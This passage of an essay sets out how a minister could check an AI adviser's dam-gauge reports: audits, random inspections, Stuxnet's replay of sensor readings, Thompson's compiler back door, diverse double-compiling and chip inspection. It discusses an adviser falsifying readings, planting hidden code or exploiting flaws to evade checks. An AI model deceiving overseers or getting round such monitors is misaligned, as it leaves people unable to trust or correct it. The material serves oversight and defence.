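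Short programs with published, fixed rules can do part of this work. Google keeps a log of packages for the programming language Go, and anyone can run a program that downloads the whole log and checks that no version of a package appears with two different hashes. A similar program for the dams could list every gauge that is above its limit, has risen by more than 20 centimetres in an hour or has missed a reading. As with a keyword search, anyone can repeat the result, and an engineer can read all the rules in an afternoon. AI may have helped to write such a program. Valsorda had an AI tool, Claude Code, build the basic version of his server before he added the log. But the rules stay the same from day to day, and people can test them on made-up readings with known answers.

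Fixed rules catch only the problems their authors anticipated. A limit on the water level won't catch a gauge whose stuck probe has shown exactly 41.8 metres for three days, unless someone has added a rule for that. Fixed rules also work best on gauge readings and are poorly suited to photographs and notes, such as the keeper's remark about brown water.

Engineers can also check a small part of the data by hand. They might plot the 96 readings from each of 30 gauges on graph paper and compare the curves with the adviser's description. A Merkle proof for each reading shows that they are using the logged data and not a copy prepared for them. They can even check a photograph this way. If a digit on the staff covers 20 by 30 pixels, they can print the 600 raw values and shade in the dark ones with a pencil. For a large, well-lit digit, that should be enough to tell a 3 from an 8 without camera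 software. However, 30 gauges out of 4,000 have less than a 1% chance of including any particular dam, so hand checks test the adviser's general reliability and will probably miss a single false report.

Rival analysts can cover all the data. The minister could give the log to a university, a foreign dam agency and an insurance company that would have to pay for a flood, and each could check the root to confirm that they all had the same data. She shouldn't expect them to agree. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) reports that 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams were honest but had made different reasonable choices, for instance about which other facts to take into account. Analysts have fewer such choices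 to make when judging whether a reservoir is above its limit than when judging whether a dam is likely to fail. If the rivals did agree, it might be only because they had all used the same AI model.

Disagreement between analysts is useful if the minister requires each one to name the log entries behind every claim. If the adviser reports that all is well and the insurer warns about one dam, the insurer has to cite particular readings, and the minister can check that they are in the log. She then has 96 numbers to look at instead of 384,000, few enough to read herself.

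## Direct observation and random spot checks

A log can prove to the minister that nobody has changed the 96 readings since the gauge sent them, but it can't prove that the water ever stood at those levels. To find that out, someone has to go to the dam and look. Natanz, an Iranian uranium plant, shows how much outside observers can learn and miss. Between about 2007 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer program that followed fixed instructions and contained no AI, attacked the plant while hiding its effects from the operators.

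### Stuxnet at Natanz

The plant enriches uranium in centrifuges, metal cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes two separate attacks in Stuxnet's code. The older one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack, so the operators' screens showed normal pressure and the automatic alarms received the same false readings. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this attack was apparently active by late 2007. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

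In 2009 the attackers turned to the speed of the centrifuges. Stuxnet ordered them to speed up from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which takes the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the program that updated the speed readings, whereas many accounts claim that this attack also replayed recorded readings. Any screen displaying the speed would have stayed at the last normal value, which would have looked right because the speed hardly changes in normal operation. But Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets.

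The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had its own cameras at the doors of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment over about six months from late 2009. Inspectors later examined each item, and two diplomats put the number of centrifuges removed at 900 to 1,000. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that up to 10% of the machines might fail in an ordinary year. With about 8,700 installed, that would be roughly 430 in six months, so the plant was replacing centrifuges at least twice as fast as usual.

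The inspectors could tell from this roughly how many machines had left and that the number was unusually high. They also reported that 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant were disconnected. They couldn't tell why. Iran told them that the machines had stood idle and needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a plausible cause but couldn't rule out badly made parts, and Iran had never let the IAEA see the control equipment closely enough to identify it. In October 2010 Olli Heinonen, who had until recently run the agency's inspections, still blamed an old design and a shortage of components, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heinonen in Haaretz* (2010). The plant's output didn't reveal the problem either, because production of enriched uranium rose during the months when so many machines were failing.

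The explanation came instead from a Belarusian security company, which found the malicious files in mid-2010 while investigating why some computers in Iran kept restarting (Zetter, *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*). This discovery did not prove that Stuxnet had broken those centrifuges. Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers it infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

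The cameras gave the inspectors good evidence of a problem, but no evidence that the screens inside the plant were wrong. The agency had installed the cameras to guard against cheating by Iran, and they happened to record something nobody was looking for. Stuxnet could replay pressure readings through the control system, but the cameras didn't depend on that system, so it couldn't keep them from recording a crate in a doorway.

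Such a view lasts only as long as the host allows it. In June 2022 Iran began removing 27 of the agency's cameras and shut off a device that let inspectors follow enrichment remotely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The inspectors at least knew they had lost their view, unlike the operators watching Stuxnet's recording.

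### How many visits are enough

The minister's engineers can drive to a dam, read the painted staff and compare it with the log. Suppose a fraction *f* of the gauges is giving false readings, and the engineers choose *n* gauges at random. Each visit has a probability of 1 − *f* of reaching an honest gauge, so the chance of finding at least one false reading is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the gauges are false, 59 random visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are false, the same chance takes 299 visits. In general, it takes about 3/*f* visits, where *f* is the fraction of gauges that are false.

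The formula allows the engineers to pick the same gauge twice. If they avoid that, they need slightly fewer visits. These are the exact numbers for 4,000 gauges:

| False gauges among 4,000 | Visits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 58 |
| 40 | 288 |
| 10 | 1,035 |
| 1 | 3,800 |

Random visits, like hand checks of the log, are good at exposing widespread falsification but will probably miss a single well-chosen lie.

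If 59 visits turn up no false gauges, the minister can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are false, but not that none are. If 40 gauges were false, 59 visits would miss all of them more than half the time.

The calculation also assumes that a visit to a false gauge always exposes it. If the engineers catch only half of the false readings they encounter, they need 119 visits instead of 59. They could miss false readings if whoever falsifies them learns that an engineer is coming and restores the true ones. The engineers should therefore arrive unannounced and compare the level on the staff with the last reading the gauge logged before they came through the gate.

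A falsified reading is easier to catch the longer it lasts. With ten random visits a day, the engineers have about a 60% chance of checking any particular gauge within a year. If a gauge is false for only one day, the chance that they check it that day is 1 in 400.

The minister can improve these odds by concentrating on the dams where a false reading would do the most harm. If 40 dams stand above large towns, 38 visits give each of them a 95% chance of being checked. But she should keep some visits for the other 3,960, which would otherwise go unchecked.

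### Software independence in elections

Election officials have dealt with a similar problem for two decades. Some American voting machines recorded votes only electronically. Recounts relied on those same records, so they couldn't show whether the software had changed any votes.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a standard for avoiding this. They call a voting system software-independent if any change that a hidden software fault makes to an election result can be detected. Rivest (2008), in a paper of the same title, suggests testing for this by imagining that you could secretly replace all of the system's software with your own. If you could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Rivest considers it effectively impossible to find every error in such complex programs, so he advises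 officials to "verify the election results, not the voting system". That advice suits learned models at least as well, since nobody can confirm that a large model is correct by reading its weights.

Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner meet the standard. If the scanner miscounts, people can detect the error by counting the paper, and they can correct the result without holding the election again. Rivest calls this strong software independence. With a weakly independent system, people can detect that the result is wrong but can't recover the right one.

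American guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle in 2021. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues formalized it mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) and found some gaps. Whether a system has the property depends on which audits are available. A system may meet the standard if officials can use a costly forensic test, but not if nobody can afford the test or the law doesn't provide for it. Taken literally, the original definition also accepts a system that raises an alarm at every election, like the auditors in Christiano's story who always found a problem.

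Jamroga and colleagues also stress that being able to check a result is different from checking it. They cite considerable evidence that voters who use a touchscreen rarely look at the ballot it prints for them. Officials could then count a false printout as the paper record.

The standard doesn't cover influence on the voter. Rivest's example is a screen that displays one candidate's name slightly more brightly. Until the voter has chosen, there is no correct record to check against. A writing assistant that nudges a keeper towards "within normal limits" before he fills in his logbook goes undetected for the same reason.

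The painted staff lets the minister check her gauges without relying on their software, but it shows only the current water level, unlike a ballot, which still carries its mark weeks later. If keepers wrote down the level in ink every morning, engineers could check the logged readings for past days too. Hydrologists also use a crest-stage gauge, a pipe with ground cork inside. The cork floats up with the water and sticks at the highest level, so an engineer can read a flood's peak days later.

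### Risk-limiting audits

Officials can check an election result without recounting every ballot. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine a random sample by hand and keep adding ballots until the sample strongly supports the reported winner or they have counted everything. *Auditing Elections* explains that a risk limit of 5% means that if a full hand count would show a different winner, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to that count. This holds whether the error came from a bug, a hacker or a badly adjusted scanner.

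*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes two types of audit. One of these, *ballot polling*, works somewhat like an opinion poll, but the auditors sample paper ballots instead of people. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates) presents one such method. Suppose the machines reported that one candidate beat another by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.1 for every sampled ballot that favours the reported winner and by 0.9 for every ballot that favours the loser, and stop when it reaches 20.

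If the reported shares are right, ballots for the reported winner turn up often enough that the number reaches 20 after about 600 ballots on average. If the election was actually a tie, the two factors are equally likely and average exactly 1, so the number doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, which is the 5% risk limit. If the reported winner lost, the chance is even smaller.

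A *comparison* audit needs far fewer ballots because it uses the machine's record of each one. The auditors draw a ballot and check whether the machine read it correctly. A misread ballot can shift the margin by at most two votes, by taking one from the true winner and giving it to the other candidate, so the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots to turn a tie or a loss into a 10% lead. This is the same problem as finding one false gauge when 5% are false, so about 59 ballots without an error would be enough. The usual formula gives about 62 because it leaves a little room for minor errors.

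The difference grows as elections get closer:

| Reported margin | Ballot polling, average | Comparison, if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 600 | about 62 |
| 1% | about 60,000 | about 620 |

Comparison takes more work if the machines keep only a total for each batch of ballots. doc.surf's *Risk-limiting audit* gives an example with 64,000 ballots in batches of 500, a margin of 8% and a risk limit of 10%. Officials would have to examine about 80 ballots if they compared individual ballots, 700 if they used polling, or 13,000 if they compared whole batches. The ministry should keep each gauge's readings for the same reason. If the adviser reports only a regional average, an engineer has to visit every dam in the region to check that one figure.

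These sample sizes depend mainly on the margin and very little on the number of voters, so about 600 ballots are enough for a large city or a whole country. A small sample works because an election result is a total, and one misread ballot among a million almost never changes the outcome. The minister could check the country's total stored water in a similar way. But one false gauge can leave a town without warning of a flood, so she can't use a small sample to confirm that every dam is safe.

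### Records, lists and dice

An audit of this kind needs a durable physical record that the software can't rewrite. *Auditing Elections* calls an audit that relies on an untrustworthy paper trail "security theater". Somebody also has to guard the paper, and a Carter Center guide drafted by Fryklund calls for a complete chain of custody, an account of who held the ballots at every moment. If the dam keepers' logbooks serve as the physical record, the ministry could have the keepers write with carbon paper and send in the copies every week, so that nobody could replace a page at the dam without creating a mismatch with the copy.

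Officials also need a complete list to draw the sample from. In elections this is the ballot manifest, which shows how many ballots each box contains. IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) lists it as a prerequisite. Officials should make this list without relying on the voting software. If the adviser supplies the list of gauges and leaves one out, the engineers will never visit that gauge, however randomly they choose. The minister could compile her own list from old paper maps and the dams' construction permits.

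Finally, nobody should be able to predict or influence the choice. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) requires officials to publish the algorithm that selects the ballots and the random number that starts it. Observers can then repeat the selection, and they must be allowed to see every ballot the auditors examine. The minister can make her selection without a computer. She can number her gauges from 0000 to 3999, roll four ten-sided dice and roll again if the result is 4000 or higher. She should roll only after the day's readings are in the log and their root is in print, because anyone who knew the choice earlier could correct those few readings and falsify the rest.

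The destination also has to stay secret until the engineers arrive, which is difficult if they book cars and hotels through software the adviser can read. Inspectors made some of their visits to Natanz at random times. Arms Control Wonk (2008) argued that to make weapons-grade uranium there unnoticed, Iran would have had to fool the cameras and also gamble on when the inspectors would come.

Unless the minister goes herself, she still relies on the engineers to report truthfully what they saw. Sending two people who don't usually work together makes it harder for either to make up a visit.

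### What a visitor can miss

Ten teams that each reach two dams a day would need 15 days to make 299 visits, and a flood may be over by then. Random checks can therefore help the minister decide before a flood how far to trust her gauges, but during the flood she has to send people where something already looks wrong.

People can't see or hear some dangers. Water pressure inside an earth dam can rise for weeks before anything shows on the surface. Engineers need an instrument to measure it, but the instrument can be simple. Many dams have open pipes that run down into the fill, and an engineer can lower a weighted tape into one to measure the water level. She can see how the tape works and check it against another tape. An electronic pressure cell buried in the fill is more convenient, but nobody can dig it up to check it, and even sealing a sensor, as is done for treaty monitoring, protects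 only the reading it takes.

People can stage a scene for a visitor as well as for a camera, but a visitor can decide on the spot what to examine. If she suspects that someone has repainted the staff gauge, she can measure down to the water from the top of the dam. If the keeper shows her a dry gallery, she can ask to see the next one. Because nobody can predict when she will come, anyone staging a scene has to keep it up all the time.

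### Hearing aids, earbuds and glasses

AI may also filter the visitor's own senses. In 2024 Phonak, a Swiss maker of hearing aids, launched a model with a chip for a neural network that separates speech from background noise. This helps in a restaurant, but in a dam's gallery it may quiet the trickle of water along with other background noise. The engineer would then be in much the same position as the technicians at Natanz, whose headsets blocked the sound of the centrifuges changing speed.

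Earbuds and glasses can change what people hear and read. Apple's AirPods gained live translation in 2025, so someone listening to a keeper who speaks another language may hear a model's wording instead of his. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, also from 2025, can show captions and translations in front of the eye, but the wearer still sees everything else directly through the lens. A headset that shows the surroundings through cameras replaces the entire view, so it has all the weaknesses of a phone camera.

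Most people can avoid this by taking the device off, but someone who needs a hearing aid may not be able to work without it. Many hearing aids let the wearer choose a setting with less noise reduction. The ministry could also pair the wearer with a colleague, and both should look for water as well as listen for it.

### Loss of unaided skill

People who have grown used to AI may observe less well even when no device is on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a small camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when doctors went back to working without AI.

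Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

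The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. Critics pointed to the heavier workload, since tired doctors may miss more. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but the patients may have differed in ways they did not measure. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

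The results with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. Since trials have generally found that AI raises detection, something besides lost skill had probably changed. It also seems unlikely that such experienced doctors would forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have searched less intently because they had got used to the system pointing things out. That would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but they would still miss adenomas.

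The minister doesn't need to worry much about keepers losing the ability to read a number off a staff, since it takes little skill. But recognising that a damp patch is new, or that seepage has begun to turn brown, takes years of experience that younger keepers may never get if drones with crack-finding software take over the inspections. The ministry could have each keeper inspect part of his dam unaided once a month and write down what he finds before he sees the drone's results. An engineer can check the places where the two disagree, and over the years the ministry would learn how much the keepers and the drones each miss.

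## The chips, compilers and software beneath every channel

An engineer can read a painted staff without a computer, but most of the minister's other checks need one. A program on a chip in each gauge signs the readings, and another program on the minister's computer checks the signatures. AI may have written either program or helped design the chip it runs on. If so, a sceptic could object that no signature, hash or log is free of AI, however carefully the ministry uses these checks.

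### How much AI writes and designs

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated about 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, and that engineers approve this code (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he has since called the percentage "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code the company touches.

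Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports even higher figures. Its *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged in May 2026. The prospectus for the company's planned share sale says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that Anthropic concedes that several of its operating figures haven't been verified by outsiders.

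All these numbers come from companies that sell AI coding tools. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a similar claim in late 2025. Even if the true shares were half as large, the ministry probably couldn't buy a new phone or server without some AI-written code in it. A gauge from 2015 may still run its original program, but the computers that handle its readings often get new software.

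AI also helps design chips. In 2021 Google researchers described in *Nature* a machine-learning system that places the large blocks of a chip. Google has since used it, under the name AlphaChip, for several generations of its own AI processors. Other researchers dispute that it beats older placement software, but not that Google uses it. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly revises programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that a coming chip would include the simplified circuit. Synopsys, a large supplier of design software, announced in early 2023 that customers had used its AI tool on 100 commercial chips. These accounts also come from the companies themselves.

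### Writing a program and controlling it

Even if a model wrote the gauge's program, the finished program follows fixed rules and is not itself a learned model. The model that wrote it plays no further part, so the gauge can still meet the strict standard of absence.

For the adviser to control the gauge through its code, the model that wrote the code would need to have hidden a change in it, perhaps years before anyone knew what the minister would ask. The change would need to have survived review and testing, and to take effect at the right moment, such as when the level was above 41 metres. The adviser would also need to be that same model, share its aims or know how to trigger the change.

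An honest mistake is far more likely than deliberate tampering. It could still be dangerous, but a logger that rounds badly does so regardless of what the adviser has told the minister, and engineers can find the error by comparing the gauge's readings with the measuring staff.

The adviser could also gain control of code it didn't help write. Buchanan forged a signed Pixel photograph by exploiting flaws in other people's software, and a skilled adviser might exploit flaws in a program written entirely by people. So the minister should worry more about whether anyone can check what the code does than about who wrote it.

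### Thompson's hidden change

Checking software is difficult because people read the source code that programmers write, but chips run machine code. A *compiler* translates source code into machine code, the numbers that a chip executes. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated how a compiler could add a change to the machine code that doesn't appear in the source code.

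Programmers often write a compiler in its own language and compile it with the previous version, so information can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) illustrates this with the vertical tab, a character written as `\v` in C. At first, somebody has to state in the compiler's source that `\v` stands for the number 11. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. The next compiler will still produce 11 because the old one supplies it, even though the number is no longer in the source.

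Thompson used the same trick to plant a back door. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source. The source of the compiler and of the login program was then clean, but every new compiler built from it still contained the back door. His code, which the programmer Russ Cox published in 2023, is only about a hundred lines long.

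A compiler could recognise the gauge's program in the same way and make it report 39.8 metres for any level above 41. The gauge would then sign the false figure with a valid signature. An engineer could read the source code of both the program and the compiler line by line and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that such changes get harder to detect at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor.

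### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that can expose Thompson's trick. An engineer needs the suspect compiler A, its source code S and a second, unrelated compiler T. If A(S) means the program that A produces from S, she takes four steps:

1. She compiles S with A and confirms that she gets A back, so A(S) = A. A compromised compiler passes this step too, but it shows that she has the right source and settings.
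2. She compiles S with T, which gives her a new compiler, B = T(S).
3. She compiles S again, this time with B, which gives her D = B(S).
4. She compares D with A, bit for bit.

B and A contain different machine code, because T and A translate source code in different ways. But both should do what S describes, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If A does only what S describes, then B(S) = A(S) = A, and D matches A exactly. If A contains Thompson's changes, T doesn't put them into B, so B can't put them into D, and D differs from A.

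The engineer could use T for everything instead of A, but then she would depend on T alone. With the test, a forger has to compromise both compilers in the same way. Wheeler successfully applied the test to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, with an Intel compiler as T.

The test rests on several assumptions:

- T contains no hidden change aimed at S. It may be slow, and it may even contain other back doors. An old compiler is a good choice, because someone writing it in 1995 could hardly have prepared it to recognise source code from 2026. If a model writes T for the purpose, it may share a flaw with an A from the same model.
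- T can compile S correctly. An old compiler may not support everything that new source code uses.
- The compiler described by S always produces the same output from the same input. In an early trial with a small compiler called tcc, Wheeler got a mismatch partly because the compiler had copied meaningless leftover bytes from memory into its output.
- The computer that runs the test, and the program that compares the files, don't falsify the result.

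A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, S. If someone has written a back door into S, both A and D will contain it, so somebody still has to read S.

### Reproducible builds and a 357-byte start

Engineers can compare ordinary programs in a similar way. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many builds aren't, often because the tools record the time or a folder name, which programmers have to remove. With a reproducible build, the gauge's maker could publish its source, and the ministry, a university and a foreign dam agency could each compile it and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the file in the gauges. If the maker had added anything to that file that wasn't in the published source, the hashes wouldn't match.

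But if they all use the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same compromised file, and they will also reproduce anything harmful in the source. In 2024 a contributor who had spent more than two years winning the trust of a volunteer project planted a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. The contributor hid the harmful code in what looked like test files. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered it because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

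Another approach is to avoid starting from a large compiler that nobody can inspect. *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%*, from the free operating system project GNU Guix, calls software bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a binary seed (ready-made machine code) that people can't build from source. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, also from GNU Guix, describes how the project's developers reduced the seed for their compilers to 357 bytes.

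This 357-byte program only converts hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) into bytes, one byte for each pair of digits. Its own source is therefore those 357 bytes written as 714 digits, with explanatory comments. A patient engineer can check every digit against the processor's manual.

The seed builds a slightly more convenient program of the same kind, which builds the next, until the chain reaches M2-Planet, a simple compiler for part of the C language. M2-Planet builds a fuller compiler called GNU Mes. The chain then goes through tcc and an old version of GCC to newer versions of GCC. Thompson's trick needs a compromised compiler to start from, and this chain starts without a compiler.

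When the Guix developers first got this build working, it still relied on a much larger ready-made program to direct it, and on an existing operating system and chip. Someone also has to read the source at every stage, which is easy for 714 digits but not for the millions of lines in GCC.

### Why chips are harder to check

Any computer can compare two files bit for bit, but there is no such test for chips, which are physical objects, no two exactly alike. A chip has thousands to billions of transistors, and the smallest parts of a modern one are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light, so an ordinary microscope can't show them. An electron microscope can, but the laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. The engineers then have to assume that the chip in the gauge is the same as the one they destroyed.

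Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inspection by comparing electron microscope images of four chips with design files in which they had made 40 small changes. Their software found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the most modern chip, whose parts were far larger than those in today's phones. The ministry would also need the chips' design files, which manufacturers rarely release.

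In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could weaken a chip's random number generator without changing the wiring, by altering only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The attacker could then guess the secret keys it produced. Another team later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, though this takes more effort than finding changes to the wiring.

Testing a chip's behaviour has limits too, because a hidden circuit may activate only on one particular input. At a million inputs per second, engineers could try every 32-bit pattern in about 72 minutes, but trying every 64-bit pattern would take about 585,000 years.

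If the engineers destroy a random sample of chips from a large delivery, they would probably miss a single altered chip, by the same arithmetic as for visits to gauges. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, has developed a method that doesn't destroy the chips. Silicon lets infrared light through, so a modified camera can photograph some chips from behind while they are still on the circuit board. The pictures show a chip's large blocks but not its individual transistors, so they would reveal a substituted chip more readily than a small change.

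### Simple circuits and old equipment

The ministry could instead choose chips simple enough to understand. The 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer, has about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it and traced its connections. A gauge can also work without a chip, using a float to move a pen across a paper chart, but then it can't sign or send its readings.

Simple chips are slow, but that hardly matters for gauges that take a reading every 15 minutes. Hutter and Schwabe (2013) computed a modern digital signature in about 23 million cycles on a small processor from a family dating back to the 1990s. At 16 million cycles per second, that takes around 1.5 seconds.

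Using equipment made before capable AI existed removes most of the doubt about AI authorship, since a chip made in 2010 can't contain a circuit designed by a later model. But it may contain human mistakes that attackers have known about for years. Supplies of old chips also run out, and dealers sometimes relabel other parts as old stock. An old chip also doesn't resolve any doubts about new software loaded onto it.

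In *The Importance of Full-Stack Openness and Verifiability*, an essay from September 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argues for checkable equipment at every level. He points out that private conversation, money and health increasingly depend on digital systems. If people even suspect a back door in such a system, they have to judge it by whether someone they trust built it. He therefore wants software and hardware to be open, so that anyone can study and reuse the designs, and verifiable, ideally by the users themselves.

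This would be expensive. Manufacturers that publish their designs help their competitors, and a processor that is easy to verify is usually slower than one built for speed. Few users own an electron microscope, so most would have to trust a laboratory. Phone buyers would notice the higher price and lower speed, but both may be acceptable for a gauge that sends four bytes every 15 minutes.

### Finding flaws and proving their absence

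AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to protect important software. The company says the difficulty now is repairing flaws fast enough, which is a problem for equipment that is rarely updated, such as a mountainside gauge last updated in 2015. In tests, AI agents have also carried out supply-chain attacks, planting harmful code in software that other people install.

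Suppose a program has *k* flaws. Defenders find and fix each one with probability *p*, and an attacker finds each one with probability *q*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that is still open is

1 − (1 − q(1 − p))ᵏ.

If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the attacker has an 85% chance with twenty flaws but only a 9% chance with one. Keeping the gauge's program short therefore helps a great deal, because a shorter program has fewer flaws. The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same model and the defenders search first, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the defenders have already fixed.

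Even a good search can't show that no flaws remain. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

A *machine-checked proof* can rule out whole classes of flaws in a program. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what the program must do, and a proof that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step of the proof against fixed rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy. The minister could even accept a proof from the adviser itself, as long as her engineers wrote the specification and ran the checker.

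The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C did what the specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years and was about 200,000 lines long. Later work extended it to the machine code, so the result no longer depended on the compiler. By 2026 AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs, especially in mathematics. If they become equally good at proofs about software, a small ministry might be able to afford a proof for the software in its gauges.

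Someone still has to read the specification carefully. If it requires the program to sign every reading but not to leave the reading unchanged, a program that subtracts two metres before signing will pass. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs read secrets because processors executed instructions before it was certain they should run. Blockonomi's *Full-Stack Openness Pushes Crypto Boundaries* reports that Buterin warns of flaws at this level in systems claimed to be provably secure.

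AI is therefore likely to help attackers most with large programs that change often, and defenders most with small ones that people can specify completely. The program in a gauge is small, but the phone that a keeper uses to photograph the staff has a large operating system.

### Where the checking can stop

Thompson suggests in the subtitle of his lecture that "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." This helps less when a model wrote it. Engineers still direct and review the work, but Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the daily volume of code per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, which is too much for anyone to review with the same care.

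The minister can't keep checking each tool with another tool, but she doesn't have to for the gauges, because comparing a reading with the painted staff tests the whole chain at once. If a signed reading matches the staff on an unannounced visit, the chip, the compiler and the program all worked that day, whoever made them. The visit could still miss a hidden change that takes effect only during a flood. At the most important dams, a second sensor from an unrelated maker would guard against that, provided it also runs a separately written program.

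The computer that checks the signatures deserves more effort than any single gauge, because if it accepts forgeries, she loses the protection of all 4,000 signatures. But she needs only one or two such computers, and they can be slow and awkward. One could be an old machine that has never been online, with software that her engineers built up from the 357-byte seed. The other could have an unrelated processor and a different checking program, and she would accept a reading only if both did. Her engineers could regularly slip in a few altered readings to check that both computers reject them. An adviser would then have to fool two dissimilar machines that it can't reach over a network. Once fooling them is that hard, the ministry would do better to spend its remaining money on visits to the dams than on taking more chips apart.

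## When channels that all contain AI still give independent evidence

The two computers that check the signatures protect the minister only if they don't both accept the same forgery. Many of her other checks depend on a similar condition, because nearly every channel open to her uses AI somewhere. If she can't avoid AI, she has to rely on separation between channels, and she needs to know how much is enough. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its report is true. A second copy could reveal a smudge in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, because the same press printed both.

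### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe him than he gave alone. A short calculation shows why. Let H be a claim, such as "the water at this dam is below its limit", and let X and Y stand for two sources' assertions of it. As with the keeper's reports of leaks, what counts is how much likelier these assertions are if H is true than if H is false:

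P(X,Y | H) / P(X,Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The last bracket contains everything that Y adds. A blind follower always agrees, so it equals 1/1. A follower who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, makes it 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. So once X has asserted H, Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y | X, H) > P(Y | X, not H),

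which means that Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when H is false.

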